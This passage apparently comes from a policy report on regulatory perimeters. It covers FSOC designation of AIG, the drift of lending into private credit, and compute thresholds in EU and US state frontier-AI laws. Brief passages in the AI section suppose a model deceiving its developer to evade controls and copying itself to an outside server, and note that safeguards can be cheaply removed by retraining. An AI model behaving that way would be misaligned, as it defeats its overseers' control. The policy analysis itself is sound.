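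The council had a reasonable argument for ignoring the likelihood of distress, because the statute concerns the effects a company's distress could have. An official finding that a firm is likely to fail could also start a run on it. But the council still had to follow its own guidance and estimate losses properly. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether the council must weigh costs.

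### Six votes to release AIG

The Financial Stability Oversight Council voted six to three to release AIG from federal supervision, with SEC chairman Jay Clayton recused. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) identifies the opponents as the heads of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The decision needed two-thirds of the voting members, which would have been seven votes out of ten. According to the council's minutes, its chairman, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, decided that a recused member did not count as a voting member, which reduced the total to nine and the required majority to six. Fox Business' *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight* reported that council members disagreed about whether the vote was legal.

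The argument for release was that AIG had become a different company. It had sold businesses worth billions of dollars, and the council decided that it was no longer critical to the financial system, according to *U.S. regulatory council votes to remove AIG's systemically risky label* (Schroeder and Price, 2017). Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, voted for release, although she called the original designation sensible in *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen* (2017). Her support makes it hard to attribute the decision to the new administration alone.

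Gelzinis (2017), in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*, accepted that AIG was much smaller and simpler than at the height of the crisis but argued that the $500 billion insurer had not changed fundamentally. Democratic senators Warren and Whitehouse (2017) warned the council that AIG might have to sell other assets to meet calls for cash. AIG had wound down most of AIGFP's old derivatives, so a repeat of 2008 through credit default swaps was unlikely. The opponents' better point was that a large life insurer can still face sudden demands for cash. After the release, no federal agency supervised AIG as a whole.

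### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

The council issues guidance on how it will use its power. It regards the guidance as non-binding, but the MetLife judgment showed that a court may hold the council to it. In 2019 the council adopted tests much like those Collyer had asked for. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped them, and in March 2026 it proposed restoring them.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
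|---|---|---|---|
| Where the council starts | With activities | With whichever tool fits the risk | With activities |
| Cost-benefit test | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimate of how likely distress is | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a "threat" | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |
| Time to fix problems before designation | No set period | No set period | Generally 180 days |

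To start with activities, the council looks for risky products or practices across markets and then works with the agencies that already regulate them. Under the proposal, it could also notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask for a reply by a set date, but it could not order the agency to act. The council would consider designating a firm only if this approach failed. It would then tell the firm or its regulators what to fix. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* calls this step an "off-ramp".

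Unlike the 2019 guidance, the proposal would also have the council ask whether existing regulation imposes undue burdens that hold back economic growth, and treat such burdens as a possible risk to financial stability. The council would no longer have to find that a firm's distress was reasonably likely, which would ease one of the hardest parts of the test.

Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) says the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The council had already gone more than a decade without designating a firm, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, welcomed the change in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). The council itself says the main drawback is delay, because designating a firm at once might be a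 better way to handle some threats.

The council voted unanimously for the proposal on March 25, 2026, and took comments until May 14. It heard a summary of the comments at its July meeting and was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The official account of its next meeting, which newsroomamerica.com carried as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), does not mention the guidance. The council had not published a final version by early October, so the 2023 guidance remained in force.

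### The committee that did not meet

The council has a committee to help it consider, make and review designations. The committee's charter requires it to meet every quarter. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee did not meet during the period under review, December 2019 to July 2024.

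The oversight council explained that nobody had identified or selected a company for designation, so the committee had nothing to do. Two other committees met regularly and monitored threats to the financial system. The auditors accepted this and found no problem with how the oversight council had carried out its legal duties. They suggested changing the charter to require the committee to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

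The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how hard anyone looked for candidates. The period includes March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to support money market funds for the second time in twelve years. It also includes the first eight months of the 2023 guidance, so removing the 2019 hurdles did not by itself lead to any designations. The auditors declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate, because the council was about to replace it.

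### Should supervisors start with firms or activities?

Proposals to designate AI developers raise the same choice between designating firms and regulating activities. In finance, the first argument for regulating activities is Goodhart's boundary problem, since designating one firm may only send its customers to a rival. A rule for the product applies equally to both firms and also covers small firms that are all taking the same risk. The agency that already regulates the product also usually knows it better than the Financial Stability Oversight Council does.

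The case for supervising firms is that the same activity can be harmless at one company and dangerous at another. A bond fund without debt can survive a fall in mortgage prices that would ruin a company that borrows overnight and has to post collateral. A supervisor also needs to see the whole company to add up its exposures.

Suppose the council had existed in 2005, with the 2026 proposal in force but without Dodd-Frank's swap rules. If it had noticed AIG's swaps on CDOs, it would have struggled to find an agency to write to, because no regulator claimed authority over them. In its 2019 guidance, the council named activities outside every regulator's authority as a possible reason to designate a firm, so AIG would have been an obvious candidate for designation. If Dodd-Frank's swap rules had also been in force, their initial margin requirements would probably have made much of the business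 unprofitable, even if the council had not designated AIG.

AIG might still have escaped designation under the cost-benefit test. If its failure would have cost the economy $500 billion and Federal Reserve supervision would have cost $100 million a year, designation would have had to reduce the annual chance of failure by at least 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile. Companies rated AA, as AIG was after March 2005, have historically defaulted at a rate of roughly 0.02 percent a year. To justify designation, a council that trusted the rating would have had to believe that supervision could remove the entire risk.

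The procedure would also have been slow. AIG would have had 180 days to fix its problems, and the hearing and final vote could have taken another 120, for a total of about ten months. If the 180 days had begun in January 2005, the council might not have designated AIG until late October, shortly before AIGFP decided to stop covering subprime CDOs. The Federal Reserve could still have made AIGFP hedge or raise capital in 2006.

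Regulating activities would have been less likely to catch the securities lending. The council could have written to the state regulators, who already had the necessary power. But insurers normally lend out bonds, and a review of the whole market could easily have missed that AIG put much more of its borrowers' cash into mortgage securities than other lenders did. A rule limiting how lenders could invest that cash would have worked, but in Dodd-Frank, Congress only told the SEC to make securities lending more transparent.

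A supervisor of the whole company had a better chance of seeing the combined risk. It could have asked AIG why its securities lending affiliate was buying more mortgage securities just as AIGFP was pulling back from subprime CDOs. A simple stress test on 2007 figures would have shown that a 10 percent fall in the price of mortgage-related securities would increase protection buyers' claims on AIGFP by up to $7.8 billion and cost the securities lending pool almost $6 billion.

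OTS could already have asked for such a test. Giving its job to the Federal Reserve in 2005 would have helped only if the Fed's examiners had been more sceptical of AAA-rated mortgage securities at AIG than they were at Citibank.

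## 2013 to 2026: did stricter bank rules move lending outside banks?

After the crisis, US banks had to hold more capital, and the largest had to pass annual stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Goodhart's boundary argument predicts that lending would then move to firms the new rules did not cover. Some lending did move, but economists disagree about how much of the shift the rules caused and which rules mattered.

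### The 2013 guidance on risky corporate loans

In 2013 federal bank supervisors revised their guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often because a private equity firm has borrowed to buy them. The guidance still allowed these loans, but supervisors commonly treated debt above six times a company's annual earnings as a sign of danger. Regulated banks noticeably reduced their term lending to companies with weak credit ratings only after supervisors clarified the guidance in 2014. The delay suggests banks were waiting to see how strictly supervisors would apply the guidance.

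*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that the guidance drew nonbanks into this market, and that the nonbanks may have borrowed from banks to fund the loans. If so, the banks replaced risky loans to companies with loans to the companies' new lenders.

Chernenko, Erel and Prilmeier (2022) found that mid-sized publicly traded companies with negative earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) were about 35 percentage points less likely to borrow from banks than from nonbanks. They attributed two-thirds of nonbank lending to regulatory constraints on banks, according to the survey *Private Credit Markets* (2026). But a cautious bank might turn away a company that is losing money even if no supervisor objected.

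The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew from the guidance in December 2025, but the Federal Reserve, the third agency behind it, did not. If the guidance pushed lending out of banks, some of that lending should now return, although the Federal Reserve still supervises the parent companies of the largest banks.

### Mortgages: regulation or technology?

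Nonbanks' share of new home mortgages nearly doubled from 2007 to 2015, and online "fintech" lenders grew especially fast. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tested how much of this growth was due to regulation. They used four changes that affected some parts of the country more than others:

- higher capital requirements
- changes affecting mortgage servicing rights, which are rights to collect borrowers' payments for a fee
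- lawsuits over mortgages
- the transfer of thrifts to the Comptroller's supervision after the Office of Thrift Supervision closed

Banks reduced their lending more where these changes hit harder, and nonbanks partly filled the gap. In a model of the mortgage market, regulation accounted for roughly 60 percent of nonbanks' growth and technology for 30 percent. In a 2017 draft, the figures were up to 55 percent for regulation and 35 percent for technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*.

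The comparison between places is good evidence that regulation mattered. The percentages are less certain because they depend on the model. "Regulation" here also includes lawsuits, not only supervisors' rules. In a later model, Buchak and colleagues found that disruptions to the market where lenders sell their mortgages, such as large-scale bond buying by the Federal Reserve, affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did.

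Customers also seem to have chosen fintech lenders for better service, since they paid 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Fintech lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two government-controlled companies therefore bear much of the risk of default on fintech loans, whereas private investors bore it on New Century's loans.

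### Banks short of capital sold more loans

Irani and colleagues studied syndicated loans, in which several lenders each fund a share of one large corporate loan. They used bank supervisors' confidential register, which shows who owned each share from 1993 to 2014, even after the original lender sold it.

Irani and colleagues found that, across the register, when two banks held shares of the same loan, the bank with less capital was more likely to sell. The loan's quality cannot explain the difference, because both banks held the same loan. The pattern was stronger when funding was scarce across the market, and banks with little capital were especially likely to sell loans that were going bad, against which they had to hold more capital.

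Nonbanks held 23.1 percent of the average loan. Where the banks' average capital ratio was 2.1 percentage points lower (one standard deviation), the nonbank share was 3.25 points higher. A bank might be short of capital for reasons that also made it want to sell loans, so Irani and colleagues looked for shortages unrelated to corporate lending. The US version of Basel III, the international capital standard agreed after the crisis, contained surprises that left some banks with less capital than they needed. These banks also sold more loans, and nonbanks again bought them.

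This is strong evidence that capital rules can move loans, but the measured effect is modest. Most of the data also come from before the new rules took effect, so they cannot explain how private credit grew after 2014.

In 2008, loans in the register with more nonbank owners were less likely to be renewed, and their prices fell further. A one-standard-deviation increase in the nonbank share accounted for about a fifth of the average fall in loan prices that year. The effects were strongest for loans owned by securities dealers and hedge funds, whose own funding could disappear quickly. Nonbanks with stable funding and well-capitalized banks were able to buy loans during the crisis, but not enough to offset the shock.

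### Private credit funds have more capital than banks

Private credit consists largely of loans that investment funds make directly to companies. *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2025) quotes Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, as saying that private credit firms were "dancing in the streets" over a proposal to tighten bank capital rules. His remark reflects the usual explanation for the industry's growth, which is that funds can make the same loans as banks with less capital.

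Chernenko and colleagues tested this explanation on business development companies, funds that must publish a list of their loans every quarter. At the end of 2024 there were 164 of these funds, with $441 billion of assets, about a fifth of the private credit industry. Chernenko and colleagues calculated the capital of 111 funds that mainly made loans as if they were banks. The median fund's capital was 36 percent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with 13 percent at large banks.

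They also put the funds through a version of the Federal Reserve's stress test. The average fund lost 16.6 percent of its assets on loans and other investments over two years and earned back 8.3 percent. Its capital ratio afterwards was 30.4 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for the average bank in the Federal Reserve's 2024 test. Only one of the 111 funds finished below the 4.5 percent minimum for banks.

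Lending moved to funds whose owners put up far more capital than bank owners do, whereas in the simplest version of Goodhart's argument it moves to wherever owners can put up less. Other private credit funds could have less capital, since the law limits borrowing by business development companies but not by these other funds. Chernenko and colleagues expect them to have similar levels of capital because the banks that lend to them set their own limits, and a survey of fund managers supports this.

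### Why a bank may prefer to lend to the fund

Banks provide about two-thirds of the typical business development company's debt. The fund puts its loans into a separate company, which borrows from a bank against them. The bank usually lends up to 65 percent of the value of the best loans, so those loans would have to lose more than a third of their value before the bank lost anything.

With that much extra collateral, capital rules treat the bank's loan as the top slice of a securitization. The loan's risk weight is typically 20 percent, compared with 100 percent for a loan made directly to a company. The table shows what a bank earns in a year on each kind of loan, under Chernenko and colleagues' assumptions.

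| Per $100 lent | Loan to a company | Loan to a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and fees | $11.03 | $7.18 |
| Expected losses | $1.60 | $0.01 |
| Operating costs | $1.38 | $0.20 |
| Interest on the bank's own debt | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| Profit after 25% tax | $2.66 | $1.17 |
| Capital the bank puts up | $20 | $4 |
| Return on that capital | 13.3% | 29.3% |

The loan to the company earns more than twice as much per dollar as a loan to a fund, but it uses five times as much capital. With $20 of capital, a bank can lend $100 to a company and earn $2.66, or lend $500 to funds and earn about $5.86. For the company loan, $20 is well above the legal minimum, but Chernenko and colleagues estimate that a bank would want that much to pass a stress test with such risky loans.

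If loans to funds had the same 100 percent risk weight and the bank put up $20 for them too, its return would be only 9.2 percent. Capital rules matter more than the funds' high capital ratios suggest, because they make it cheap for banks to finance the funds. Much of the discount in risk weight is reasonable because these loans are safer, but it can disappear quickly in a deep recession. If the extra collateral is 30 percent, the risk weight stays at 20 percent until about 17 percent of the fund's loans have defaulted or are seriously overdue. It then climbs rapidly, so banks might need much more capital when it is hardest to raise.

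In March 2026 US regulators were working on new capital rules meant to encourage more bank lending. PYMNTS's *Private Credit Sector Could Benefit From New Bank Capital Rules*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the rules could also help private credit. That would make sense if banks used the capital they saved to lend more to funds.

### Avoiding the examiners

Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan also manage private credit funds. This is puzzling, because a bank can borrow more cheaply than a fund and could keep the loans itself. Chernenko and colleagues put the banks' borrowing advantage at 0.5 to 1.55 percentage points a year. A tax advantage for funds offsets some of this, and lower running costs would have to offset the rest.

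Chernenko and colleagues estimate that running a private credit business costs about 1.38 percent of its loans a year. For the fund to be the better choice, a bank's costs on the same loans would have to be 2 to 63 percent higher, depending on how much more cheaply the bank can borrow. They suspect that supervision accounts for much of the difference, and they call moving loans into a fund to avoid these costs "supervisory arbitrage". In June 2024 supervisors had 347 unresolved findings at 26 large US banks, about two-thirds of them about governance and controls.

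No one has measured the extra costs directly. Chernenko and colleagues infer them from banks' choice to use funds, and they concede that running costs alone may not explain a figure as high as 63 percent. The 2013 leveraged-lending guidance may have kept banks out of some profitable loans, or investors may be paying the funds too much in fees. But the cost explanation fits the guidance, which pushed loans out of banks without setting a capital requirement.

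### How much risk the banks kept

Viral Acharya, one of the economists who studied conduits, has since argued that banks and nonbanks are too closely connected for risk simply to leave the banks. In *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?*, Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman (2024) write that the risks have "transformed over time" rather than migrated. Banks still bear credit risk through their loans to nonbanks, and they have promised credit lines that nonbanks may use in a crisis. The share prices of banks and nonbanks tend to move together, even after allowing for movements in the overall market.

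Suppose a fund owns $100 of company loans and has borrowed $65 from a bank. The fund's investors bear the first $35 of losses, and the bank has about $2.60 of capital behind its own loan. Together they can absorb $37.60 of losses, compared with $20 if the bank had made the company loans itself, so on this measure the system has become safer. In the stress test, the average fund lost 16.6 percent on its investments, and its investors would have borne the entire loss.

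The banks could still run short of cash. Banks often provide a credit line to a company whose long-term loan comes from a fund. If a bank has promised $20 to such a company and $25 to the fund, and both ask for the money in the same month of a panic, the bank has to find $45 even though nobody has defaulted. Companies drew on their credit lines this way in 2008.

Borrowing from banks can also force a healthy fund to cut back its lending. A fund usually cannot borrow against loans that are no longer being repaid. If it can borrow 65% of the value of its good loans, a fund with $100 of them has a limit of $65. If $10 of those loans go bad, the limit drops to $58.50. A fund that owes its bank $60 then has to repay $1.50 or pledge more assets, and it can't use the credit line to make new loans. If many funds are in this position, companies lose access to credit even though the funds are solvent.

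Acharya and colleagues want regulators to treat banks and nonbanks as one system and look for new ways to make firms pay for the risks they create for others. AIMA, a trade association for investment fund managers, called regulators' concerns about private credit "misplaced". In *New study finds private credit complements bank lending*, MFA, another fund industry group, concludes that private credit has expanded the market without moving risk out of banks. It cites a September 2025 study by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, *Examining the Relationship Between Bank Lending and Private Credit*. According to MFA, the study found that companies borrowing from private credit funds were more likely to borrow from banks as well.

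One would also expect that finding if a company moved its risky long-term loan to a fund and kept its credit line at the bank. The kinds of companies the funds serve are better evidence for the industry's view. The funds specialise in private-equity-owned businesses that have few physical assets to pledge, so banks might never have made many of these loans.

### Which funds can suffer a run

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported in December 2025 that nonbanks held $256.8 trillion, or 51 percent of the world's financial assets. This includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, and the most bank-like part of the sector is about 30 percent of the total. Private credit funds manage an estimated $2.0 trillion to $2.5 trillion, at most about 1 percent of the nonbank total. FinRegRag's *Evolving Private Credit* attributes the dollar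 estimates to the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements.

Investors can leave some funds more easily than others. Many commit their money for a fixed number of years. Others own shares in a listed fund, which they can sell to other investors without the fund paying anything. The fastest-growing business development companies are unlisted funds with no end date. They usually offer to buy back up to 5 percent of their shares each quarter, but their boards can suspend the offer.

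For every $100 of assets, a typical unlisted fund of this kind has roughly $57 of investors' money and about $2.50 in cash. Buying back 5 percent of its shares costs about $2.85, so one full quarter of withdrawals could use up the cash, although the fund also receives loan repayments and may be able to borrow from its bank. If the owners of 20 percent of the shares want to leave, each gets only 25 percent of what they asked for. Investors who expect this may ask for more than they want, which makes the rush look worse.

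The limit on withdrawals still prevents the kind of run that AIG's insurers faced. A private credit fund can hold its loans until companies repay them, while its investors wait for their money. But if new investors stay away while existing ones withdraw 5 percent of the fund each quarter, the fund gradually has to shrink, and companies that need to renew their loans may have to find another lender.

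### Life insurers and offshore reinsurance

Life insurers also invest in private credit, and their funding is harder to withdraw because customers usually pay a penalty for cashing in a policy early. Insurers can reduce their capital requirements by moving business abroad. An American insurer pays a reinsurer, often in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands and sometimes owned by the same group, to take over part of what it owes policyholders. If American rules required $8 of capital for every $100 of these obligations and the reinsurer's rules required $5, a group that owned both companies would free $3 without changing its investments.

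This is an example of the border problem that Goodhart and Lastra described, and it divides responsibility much as AIG's securities lending did. If the reinsurer fails, the original insurer usually still owes its policyholders the full amount, so its state regulator has to judge whether a company supervised by another country can pay. Assets held in trust for the American insurer would help only if they kept their value. A reinsurer that had invested heavily in private credit might struggle to sell those loans quickly if the insurer needed the money.

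## 2023 to 2026: which AI developers and models the rules cover

Laws on artificial intelligence also have regulatory perimeters. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that puts safety duties on companies training the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, but not on most other developers.

The three state laws target "catastrophic risk", which they define in almost the same words. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers models that give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of their developer or user. A model that stole $2 billion in one unsupervised fraud would meet the definition, but a thousand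 separate frauds of $2 million each would not. Lost share value does not count as damage, which excludes much of the cost of a stock market crash. The EU's AI Act refers to "systemic risk", which according to the European Commission includes risks to safety, risks to fundamental rights, and loss of control over a model.

If these duties applied to everyone, a shop that adapted a chatbot to answer customers' emails would need a plan for preventing catastrophes. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses only modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened". California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also wrote into the law that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may require further legislation.

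### Counting operations

All four laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A common estimate for a language model is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

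6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the states' threshold of 10^26. A developer can do the calculation before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply.

The figure of 10^26 appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the figure.

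The state columns below follow the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU thresholds come from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

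| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duties | Compute above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Compute above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Lighter duties | Compute above 10^23 FLOP | Compute above 10^26 FLOP, any revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
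| Who falls outside | Smaller models; most modifiers; models kept off the EU market | Developers below 10^26 FLOP | The same, plus academic research at New York universities | Developers below 10^26 FLOP |
| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General and the emergency management agency |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

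The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission impose the same duties on the developer of a model below it. This power resembles designation in finance, but it applies to models instead of firms.

Under the state laws, a large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A developer that crosses 10^26 operations but has revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, and the maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

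The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models, according to JD Supra. It also counted some smaller models that a developer had trained on a larger model's output, a technique called distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and it has no clause on distillation. The first version would have fully covered a startup that had spent $2 billion on computing power but sold nothing, while the final version gives that startup only the lighter duties.

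The new New York office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which absorbed the insurance department that had supervised AIG's New York insurers.

The Illinois law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no such requirement in the other two state laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

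### Publishing and modifying a model

The state laws do not exempt open-weight models, which anyone can copy, run and alter because their trained parameters are published. The laws define "deploying" a model as making it available for use, copying or modification, which includes publishing its weights.

The EU exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork it requires. PPC Land reports that a model loses the exemption if its developer charges for it, for instance by selling commercial licences. Models that pose systemic risk also lose the exemption.

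Someone who modifies another company's model usually has no duties under the EU law unless the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes this threshold as an "indicative criterion". The guidelines that contain it are non-binding, but Slaughter and May (2025) expect them to guide enforcement.

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, someone could use up to 10^25 to modify it without becoming responsible for the result. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that people can retrain an open-weight model to change its behaviour at minimal cost, and that even well-meaning users can weaken its safeguards by accident. The EU test measures how much computation a modification used, but a small modification can do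 more harm than a large one.

The state laws also cover few companies that modify others' models, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. The original developer remains responsible for reporting incidents but may know little about what others have done with its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, which lets a report acknowledge the limits of what the developer knows when an unaffiliated party has modified the model.

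### Models, uses or firms

Lawmakers can base a rule on the model, on how people use it or on the firm that builds it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large developers as firms.

Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it does more computation after a user asks a question. A training threshold doesn't count that computation. A smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

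Training computation is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to generate some of the training text. The model exceeds the state threshold only if the second figure counts. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but it does not mention computation used to generate training text.

Rules on how AI is used can apply much more widely than lawmakers intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users can hardly be expected to detect it.

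A rule for firms can cover dangers that no single model creates, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the company's security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where one failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A company might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank supervisors have long experience with that tactic, and the state laws already count affiliates' revenue together.

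The four developers in this table are invented, and all of them offer their models in the EU and the three states.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains with 3 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue $10 billion; spends $8 billion | Main duties | Main duties | Covered |
| Trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP; no revenue; spends $2 billion | Main duties | Lighter duties, without the fines | Covered |
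| Trains with 5 × 10^24 FLOP; revenue $50 million; spends $200 million | Lighter duties, unless the Commission decides otherwise | None | Not covered |
| Retrains another company's 3 × 10^25 FLOP model with 3 × 10^21 FLOP | None | None | Not covered |

The third developer is the hardest case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule. If it found a cheaper way to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, its low spending would keep it outside the rule. Falling costs make this more likely. If the cost of reaching a given capability halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost $125 million in three years.

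They concede that they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse. They still think the biggest developers need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those firms first. That is a good argument for supervising them, but it doesn't change the third developer's position.

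In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes designating "Systemically Important AI Institutions", much as supervisors designate the largest banks. Mehta also proposes scoring each model by multiplying its training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with factors of 0.8 and 0.1, would score 8 × 10^24. If the company then connected it to many more systems and the second factor rose to 0.5, the score would be five times as high, although the model had not changed. But someone would have to estimate both factors, and a developer would have an incentive to argue for low ones.

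### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and Mehta considers this internal use one of the least governed areas of AI. Some EU duties begin while a model is still in development, but he finds that tools a company never intends to sell are largely outside any formal regime.

The state laws cover internal use only lightly. A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to someone else. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages the risks of internal use, and must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Late amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement to make such assessments public, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send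 summaries.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, including those from internal use, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. But the definition of an incident is narrow. If a model escaped from a company's test system and copied itself to an outside server without hurting anyone or damaging anything, the rule on loss of control would not apply, because it requires death or injury. The company would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

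Illinois's audits will give outsiders their first regular look at internal use under these laws, because auditors will also have to check the part of the framework that covers it.

### Federal policy on open weights

US federal policy encourages open-weight models. In July 2024, under Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements for large developers. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* left developers to decide whether to publish weights and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan is a statement of policy and does not require a safety test before release.

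Mehta considers two federal agencies to handle AI incident reports and finds that neither can compel developers to submit them. They are the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models.

Where no law applies, safety testing is voluntary. California's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models to date without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Voluntary commitments also don't cover companies that make none. The securities dealers' agreement of the 1990s, for example, left out AIG.

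An American developer that publishes a frontier model's weights therefore has binding safety duties in the United States mainly under state law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the state laws as covering any major developer, including a foreign one, whose models are accessible to users in those states. A state attorney general may still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States, and people can keep using copies of its model whether or not it pays.

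## 2024 to 2026: the evidence that AI risk moves outside the rules

A dangerous AI model can end up outside the main safety duties because a small developer built it cheaply, someone published it for anyone to copy, or it came from a country that the rules barely reach. This can happen even if nobody is trying to avoid a law, since training gets cheaper every year and companies publish models or cut prices for ordinary commercial reasons. Showing that rules push risk outside therefore requires evidence that developers or users would have acted differently without them. For conduits, economists found such evidence by comparing banks under different capital rules.

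### Cheaper training and a fixed threshold

Developers keep improving their training methods and data, so a model of a given ability takes less computation each year. Estimates of the rate commonly run from about threefold to sixfold a year, with wide margins of error. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold in the three state laws, the compute needed falls as follows:

| Fall per year | Today | After one year | After two years |
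|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The figure of 10^26 dates from October 2023. An ability that would have needed that much compute then would need between 4.6 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. At the faster rate, the compute needed would fall well below 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, within two years.

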